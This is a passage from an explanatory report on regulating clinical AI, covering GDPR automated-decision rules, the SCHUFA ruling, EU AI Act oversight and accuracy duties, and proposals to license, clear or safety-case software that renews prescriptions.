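This division suits insurance, where a wrong refusal usually hurts the patient more than a wrong approval. It would work badly for prescription renewals, where the dangerous mistake is often an approval. Letting software approve renewals but not refuse them would leave patients unprotected against unsafe ones.

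The California law also does not specify how long a professional must spend on a denial. A professional who signs a drafted denial after a few seconds has broken the rule if they did not consider the patient's circumstances, but a regulator would need the insurer's records to prove it. The law makes the software open to inspection. It does not apply to traditional Medicare, a federal programme.

### When a score counts as a decision in Europe

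Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. European data-protection authorities count decisions about access to health services as having such effects. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

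The rules are stricter for health data. A fully automated decision that uses them generally needs safeguards and either the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A European version of Doctronic's service would probably rely on consent, and patients who agreed could still contest the decision or ask for a person to intervene. The organisation normally has a month to respond to such a request, or up to three if the case is complex, which is far too long for someone who has run out of blood-pressure tablets.

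Companies might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. The EU's Court of Justice limited this option in a judgment of December 7, 2023 about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. The company disclosed only its general method, called the details a trade secret, and argued that lenders make the decisions.

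The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that applicants would lose their protection if only the lender's final step counted, because the lender could not explain a score another company calculated.

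The judgment concerned credit, but its reasoning could apply to medicine. If a hospital almost always refuses a scan when software gives a patient a low risk score, the score may be the decision, even if a clinician signs the refusal. The Court did not say how often people must follow a score before they count as drawing on it strongly. The European rule depends on what people do with the output, whereas the American exemption depends mainly on what they are able and intended to do with it.

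Greater accuracy could therefore bring software under stricter rules. Doctors have good reason to follow a tool that is right 99 percent of the time, and the more consistently they follow it, the stronger the argument that its output is a decision. A hospital could answer that its doctors check each case properly before agreeing with the tool. To prove this, it would need the kind of evidence described earlier, such as how many of the tool's errors its doctors catch.

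### Human oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system safely. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

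These duties require oversight that matches the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. They do not generally require a person to approve each case, so a device could act alone if someone could monitor it and step in. The Act is much stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Before anyone acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

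Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy and makes developers state that level, and the metric they used, in the system's instructions. A developer could comply by reporting 87 percent sensitivity for a screening test, if that was appropriate for the test's purpose. This is better than a single minimum for every system, but it leaves regulators and standards bodies to work out what is appropriate.

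None of these duties yet applies to high-risk systems. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that decide who gets public benefits. They will apply from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices. Article 22 and the existing rules on medical devices still apply.

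### Three ways to authorise clinical AI

Regulators and researchers have proposed three main ways to decide when clinical AI may act alone. Suppose a company wants its software to renew apixaban, a blood thinner, without a physician's approval. The proposals might work like this:

| | Device clearance | Licence | Safety case |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the approval covers | A product and its stated use | A defined range of work, such as renewals for stable patients | Renewing apixaban in a particular clinic |
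| Evidence before the software acts | Results on test cases, then on real patients' data or in a trial | An assessment of competence, followed by supervised practice | Local evidence on errors, bleeding checks and the handling of deferred cases |
| Evidence afterwards | Monitoring for errors and declining performance | Audits and periodic reassessment | Proof that the conditions for permission still hold |

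#### Device clearance

The FDA's discussion paper describes two stages of evidence. Developers would first run the software on standard test cases. They would then confirm the results clinically, for example by having clinicians judge the software's answers, running it on live cases without affecting care, or conducting a prospective study. Bressman objects that the system for regulating medical devices suits software with one narrow task, such as reading CT scans, while a generative model can interpret tests, choose doses and counsel patients.

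Lenz points out that developers should derive the pass mark for a test from the device's design requirements, but that the FDA's paper does not discuss how to write those requirements for software whose outputs vary. Without those requirements, a developer could run a careful test and have no good reason to choose 99 percent accuracy over 95 or 99.9.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Suppose testing before approval could not rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000. At that rate, software that renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year would make 100 unsafe renewals, and a review of a random 5 percent of renewals would find about five. Monitoring would probably reveal the problem, but patients would already have received most of the unsafe renewals. Lenz says the FDA has suggested this trade before and been reluctant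 to make it.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales but says the FDA has no objective way to place a device on them. If a small difference in classification greatly changed the requirements, companies might design products around the boundary instead of reducing risk. Groups representing health care providers want the FDA to make developers responsible for these devices' safety and performance, according to *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026).

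A clearance test can also miss what patients lose when a doctor is no longer involved. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in *JAMA Health Forum*, points out that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for check-ups. Even if software renewed every prescription correctly, a patient could miss a check-up at which a doctor would have found another problem.

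#### A licence with a defined scope

Bressman and colleagues favour licensing AI in roughly the way states license clinicians, with common standards for entry and ongoing monitoring. Passing a medical exam would not be enough, because a model can do well on exams and still invent facts, agree too readily with patients or give inconsistent answers. In *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?*, Mesko (2026) would start with a narrow scope, such as renewals for stable long-term conditions. Mesko also wants prospective studies showing that patients do at least as well as under established practice, proof that the software recognises cases it should hand over to a person, and clear liability.

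PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back* reports that lawmakers in Idaho and Iowa have advanced bills to license and audit AI that diagnoses or prescribes without human supervision. The Federation of State Medical Boards started work on recommendations in May 2026 (FSMB, *Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). In December it called for tighter oversight and accountability for AI that delivers medical services (Landi, *Medical boards group calls for tighter oversight, accountability for autonomous clinical AI*, 2026). Its recommendations would take effect in a state only if that state's board adopted them. Bressman, who wants a national framework, warns against a patchwork in which companies choose their own benchmarks and persuade regulators one at a time.

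The Chamber of Commerce objects that "competency" suggests a general, human-like ability, and wants developers to test specific tasks instead. This is a good criticism of comparing AI with doctors, because a doctor who can manage one blood thinner safely can usually be expected to notice an obvious problem with another, while software may fail on a case that looks easy to a person. The FDA's own paper borrows from medical licensing. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job.

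Licensing also works differently for software than for doctors. A doctor who loses a licence loses their livelihood, but the patients can see someone else. Suspending software used in hundreds of clinics could interrupt care for all their patients at once, so a regulator might hesitate to do it. A company can also replace a model overnight, so the licence would need to specify which changes require a new assessment.

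#### A safety case for each action

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Liu and Liu, who proposed the five levels of clinical autonomy described at the start, would base the software's authority to take an action on such a case. The case would include the remaining risks, and a separate record would list what the software may do and under what conditions. If a condition was not met, the organisation would withhold, downgrade or suspend the permission. For example, a clinic might let software renew apixaban only while it had access to current kidney test results. If the connection to the laboratory failed, the software would go back to drafting renewals for a physician.

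This proposal fits the earlier evidence best because acceptable error rates depend on the drug, the patients and what happens to deferred cases. It also requires the most work. A clinic that wanted software to renew all 192 drugs on Utah's original list might group the vitamins together, but it would need separate arguments for many of the others. Small clinics might copy the developer's case without checking whether it applied to their patients. Liu and Liu acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether the approach is practical, how much work it creates and whether it improves care.

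Safety cases have failed in other industries when the people writing them set out to confirm what they already believed. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case should have identified the danger, but those involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A clinic could similarly assume that software is safe because it is 99 percent accurate. An independent reviewer who could refuse permission would make that mistake less likely, provided the reviewer looked for ways the software could fail instead of checking that the paperwork was complete.
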